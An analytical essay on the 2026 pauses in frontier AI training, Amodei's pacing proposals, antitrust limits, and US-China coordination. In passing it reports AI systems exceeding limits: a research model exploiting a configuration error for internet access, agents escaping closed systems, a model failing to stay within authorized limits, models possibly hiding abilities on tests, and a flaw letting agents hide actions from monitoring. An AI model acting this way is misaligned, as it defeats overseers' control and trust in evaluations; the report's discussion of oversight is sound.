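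Later that month, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its closed research systems, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed without internet access on 1 October, though OpenAI announced this only on 23 October.

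The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. Shelving a model protects the public from it but doesn't necessarily slow development, because the company can still use the model for its own research.

Anthropic's delay in November was the first of these to hold up a whole new generation of models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Dario Amodei wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people intend. He said no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with the progress by January. Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse, and it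 began moving more than 100 people into safety and security work.

Again, the company did not stop everything, and smaller research projects would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The Tech Trenches post notes that Anthropic had released two new models three weeks earlier, and that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a document for investors on 26 October. Since a false statement there could bring legal trouble, the blogger accepts that the company did delay something.

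### What the pauses cost

In his November essay, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead, and an 11-day pause about an eighth. The companies therefore showed that a developer can slow down alone for a short time, but not that it can do so for a year.

Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news roundup, lists four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November, and reports that Google claimed the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents. On 29 November, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's leap to self-improvement.

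Nobody has shown that either pause moved Google ahead, although the sequence looks like what the Moloch argument predicts, with one company pressing on when another holds back. Google had almost certainly been developing these models since before OpenAI's pause in September, and Anthropic's delay had hardly begun when Google released them. OpenAI says its pause came at a "real competitive cost", but a company that wants rivals to accept similar limits has a reason to emphasize how much its own pause set it back.

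Anthropic's finances suggest that an AI company can exercise some caution and survive. Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. It still raised $81.3 billion in November, in what UA.News describes as the largest stock market listing in history. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the training delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy them that day. In the harsher version of Alexander's argument, competitors who refuse to lower their standards die out, and nothing like that happened to Anthropic.

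A pause may put a company much further behind its rivals in the future than it would today. Rodriguez notes that if OpenAI stopped for a month now, its rivals would gain about a month. If a rival had AI that could do all the work of AI research, it might gain several months in the same time, and its lead would keep growing. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work. The pauses of 2026 are therefore weak evidence about whether a company could stop in, say, 2028 without falling too far behind.

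### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The group included senior executives, according to Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

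They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down if necessary but, unlike the signatories of the 2023 letter, didn't ask anyone to stop training now. OpenAI endorsed their aim. Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without groundwork, people would either be unable to coordinate when the time came or have to do it by much worse means.

On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared, after the attack on Hugging Face, that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

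He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying those weaker models to learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026, he said, researchers had plenty to study, and even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This partly answers Nora Belrose's objection that a pause would deprive researchers of the models they most need to study.

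His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts, such as the testing organization METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

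An extra year is almost nine times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay, and longer than the lead that any American company usually has over the others. So Amodei's plan relies on a limited version of the claim that nobody can slow down alone. A company can do some useful things by itself, but it can't gain an extra year.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI offers great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, which is the case Alexander kept asking about. Amodei's point about authoritarian states is an objection only to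 a pause that they don't join.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

The November essay proposes a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models further. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

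Suppose, with invented numbers, that one generation of models takes 180 days to develop and that each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The next five generations then take 120, 80, 53, 36 and 24 days. If developers had to wait 90 days after finishing each model before starting any work on its successor, generations would be at least 90 days apart. In practice, older models and human researchers would keep working during the wait, so the gap could be shorter. The wait would still give people some time to study each model before it helped build another.

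Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. Safety work is exempt, and Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait may grow longer. The wait he would impose on everyone is four to six times as long. This difference is some of the clearest evidence from 2026 that competition limits how careful a company will be, because the same person chose one wait for his own company and wants a longer one for everyone. The 14-day wait also shows that a company will still take some care on its own.

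Amodei believes one careful company can change how the others behave, an effect he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice.

Events that autumn partly support him. OpenAI matched the promise of embedded evaluators soon after the September essay appeared. But when Anthropic announced its training delay, OpenAI proposed common standards and no new delay of its own. Embedded evaluators mainly reduce a company's secrecy, while a delay sets it back against its rivals, so it isn't surprising that the promise of evaluators spread more easily. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that this encourages other companies to go faster too.

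OpenAI's statement, published hours after the November essay, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with the limits rising as safety methods improved. OpenAI in effect described Sen's assurance problem when it said, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

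The two companies differ about who should provide the assurance. *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Diario TI's Spanish-language comparison of the two plans, notes that OpenAI relies on an agreement among companies. OpenAI's statement doesn't name anyone to check compliance with the agreement or set a penalty for breaking it. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to be able to block a model. OpenAI's plan could work in a stag hunt if somebody added a way to check compliance. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would still gain by cheating, so the penalties in Amodei's plan would be necessary.

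### Counting missiles and measuring progress

A limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves would be harder to verify than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, which limited things that inspectors could count. Missile silos show up in satellite photographs, and a country with 50 missiles too many has plainly broken the treaty. Inspectors couldn't measure self-improvement this way, because the same chips can answer customers' questions, test a model for safety or help design its successor, and a data center looks much the same from outside in each case.

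A limit on computing power, like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, weakens as training methods become more efficient. AI that does research makes this problem worse by helping to find more efficient methods.

Another approach is to measure what the models can do. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and if it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. But the result depends on the text chosen and how the model divides it into pieces. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity even if one is much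 better at research.

The problem that Astra raised applies to tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking. A model that recognizes a test might hide what it can do, so a company could pass a checkpoint in good faith while underestimating its model's abilities.

Even with a perfect measure, someone would still have to decide which work a company may do during a slowdown. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, a new model may help with safety research but not with making future models more capable. Some work does both, such as finding a better way to make a model follow instructions, which makes it safer and more useful. The Tech Trenches post objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety and capability work.

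Amodei's main answer is to embed evaluators in AI companies, because people inside a company can ask what a project is for. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. In an early trial at OpenAI, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

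According to Mowshowitz, the companies let evaluators in but gave them less than the promise implied, partly to protect trade secrets. The evaluators' independence is also in question. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much money at stake has a reason to keep its client happy, as the rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Amodei's comparison to bank supervisors fits his proposed law better than it fits a contract, because banks don't choose their government supervisors.

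Rival countries would need more than this, because China has little reason to believe an American company's evaluators. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up work on verification technology that parties can use without trusting each other. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they think the tools are worth having either way. They also say no policy should systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. A voluntary scheme tends to do that, because it burdens only those who sign it.

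### An agreement that may be illegal

If the leading AI companies agreed among themselves to slow down, they might break American competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts automatically condemn some agreements, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, and judge others by weighing the benefits against the harm. An agreement to improve AI more slowly could fall into the first group, in which case its effect on safety would probably not make it legal.

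The guide cites a 1978 Supreme Court case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members had agreed not to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competition would push engineers into cheap work that endangered the public. The court rejected this race-to-the-bottom argument, ruling that engineers could not decide for themselves that competition was too dangerous for their profession.

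Amodei's September essay therefore mentions waivers of antitrust restrictions. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the request as one for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". If companies could legally meet to discuss how fast to improve their products, they could also use those meetings to keep prices high or force out a new competitor.

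Several parts of the plan need no waiver. A company can admit evaluators on its own, and companies can do safety research together while each sets its own timetable. A law imposing the same limit on everyone would also avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private deal. A purely voluntary slowdown, which companies could otherwise arrange fastest, carries the greatest legal risk.

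### Washington and Beijing

Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the September essay on the day it appeared, and Demis Hassabis supported it more cautiously. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, as a supporter, and notes that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days before. Nvidia makes money whichever AI company wins, but it would sell fewer chips if they all slowed down.

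Donald Trump refused. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). If he meant it literally, he saw AI as a winner-take-all contest, the kind in which a pause is hardest to keep. Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead, and accepted that its lead over China limited how far democratic countries could slow down by themselves.

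On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The accord may help make embedded evaluators normal, though it doesn't change what a company gains by going faster.

The first reaction from Beijing was also hostile. China Daily, a state newspaper, wrote that American companies wanted to slow China's progress and compared their alliance to a club that wrote its rules before announcing the guest list. But it also called for cooperation on dangers that neither country could manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. In late September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the American government announced a hotline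 for AI incidents and a dialogue with China.

Agreements between the two countries could ask for very different amounts of trust:

- **Warnings.** Each side tells the other about dangerous incidents. The hotline belongs here, and neither side has to give up any speed.
- **Shared guidelines.** The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write guidelines for rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying later agreements.
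- **Limits on development.** Each side slows down and lets the other check. Here a cheat could gain a lead, so verification matters most.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to push China towards a mutual slowdown by threatening to throttle trade.

The model by Roussel and colleagues at KU Leuven supports the first part of his argument. In one scenario, the winner takes everything, luck matters little, and the United States would win 75% of the time if both countries paused. China, the laggard, would keep to the pause only if it thought a catastrophe would be at least 2.9 times as bad as victory would be good. If the American chance of winning rose to 90%, that threshold would rise to 3.7, because China would have less to lose by breaking the deal.

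Amodei wants an agreement with China, but he also wants to keep restricting its access to advanced chips. Those restrictions may widen the American lead and give American companies more time to be careful, and the US could trade them away in negotiations. But in the model, a wider lead makes the laggard less willing to pause. Sharing the benefits of AI would help. If the winner's advantage were half as large, China would keep to a pause at a cost of 1.3 instead of 3.7, even with only a 10% chance of winning. That suggests offering China a share of the gains as well as threatening its trade.

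The companies resumed most of the training they had paused in the summer, and Anthropic planned to start its delayed run in January. By the end of November, no binding limit on the speed of AI development had followed. Amodei was still asking Congress for a law, and OpenAI was still asking its rivals for common standards.

### The charge that the rules favor their authors

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because established companies can afford lawyers, auditors and safety teams, while a new competitor might not survive the same requirements. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes a similar complaint and adds that Amodei writes pages about making AI trustworthy but none about making the regulator trustworthy.

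AI companies have a clear motive for regulatory capture, which is when an industry bends rules to its own advantage. Whether they would succeed depends on the rule. Mandatory audits cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost a big one. A waiting period that applied only to frontier models would instead hold back the leaders while others caught up. A private agreement on speed would be the easiest to abuse, since the companies would write it themselves.

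Amodei also says that a federal law should leave states free to pass stricter ones, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. An industry seeking protection might be expected to want the opposite on both points. His positions make the proposal less useful for gaining such protection, though they don't prove that his motives are pure.

Other critics think he asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. They reject the assumption that AI will be safe enough if careful people build it slowly. An incumbent AI company can't easily turn a ban to its advantage, though it can try to influence how the law defines superintelligence.

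### Goertzel's critique and the name Moloch

Two days after Amodei's September essay, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) examined the motives behind it in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. He finds much of Amodei's worry reasonable but thinks it is mixed with self-interest and elitism. He sees the same mixture in the rivalry between the United States and China and, to some extent, in himself.

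His explanation begins with evolution. Competition between individuals favored people who looked after themselves, while competition between tribes favored people who made sacrifices for the group. Humans inherited both tendencies. In a small band, what was good for one person was usually good for the rest, but in a society of millions the two often conflict. People who can't satisfy both demands deceive themselves about how well they meet them. A chief executive might sincerely believe he is racing for the good of humanity when he also wants to win.

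Goertzel treats evil as an imbalance that any person, company or country can develop, usually under pressure from competition for limited resources. He concludes that people should worry less about getting powerful AI into the right hands. This is close to Alexander's view that competition can produce terrible results without any villains. But it counts against Alexander's Gardener and the case for keeping careful companies in the lead, because both depend on getting AI into the right hands.

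Self-deception is a good reason to judge companies by what they do and to let outsiders check their conduct. It is less useful for predicting whether a slowdown would work, because the theory could explain a sincere call for restraint, an insincere one or a refusal, and because people with mixed motives often keep agreements when breaking them would hurt them. Goertzel's title suggests that the plan was designed to fail, a claim that would need evidence about the plan as well as about human nature.

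People still call the pressure he describes Moloch, mainly among those who worry about AI. On 29 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, released *Visualizing Moloch*, a podcast episode with Tom Cozens about a short film on the AI race. Others use plainer terms for the same problem. Amodei writes of a race to the bottom, and Axios used "prisoner's dilemma" in its headline. However, OpenAI's complaint that it can't see what its rivals are doing sounds more like a stag hunt.
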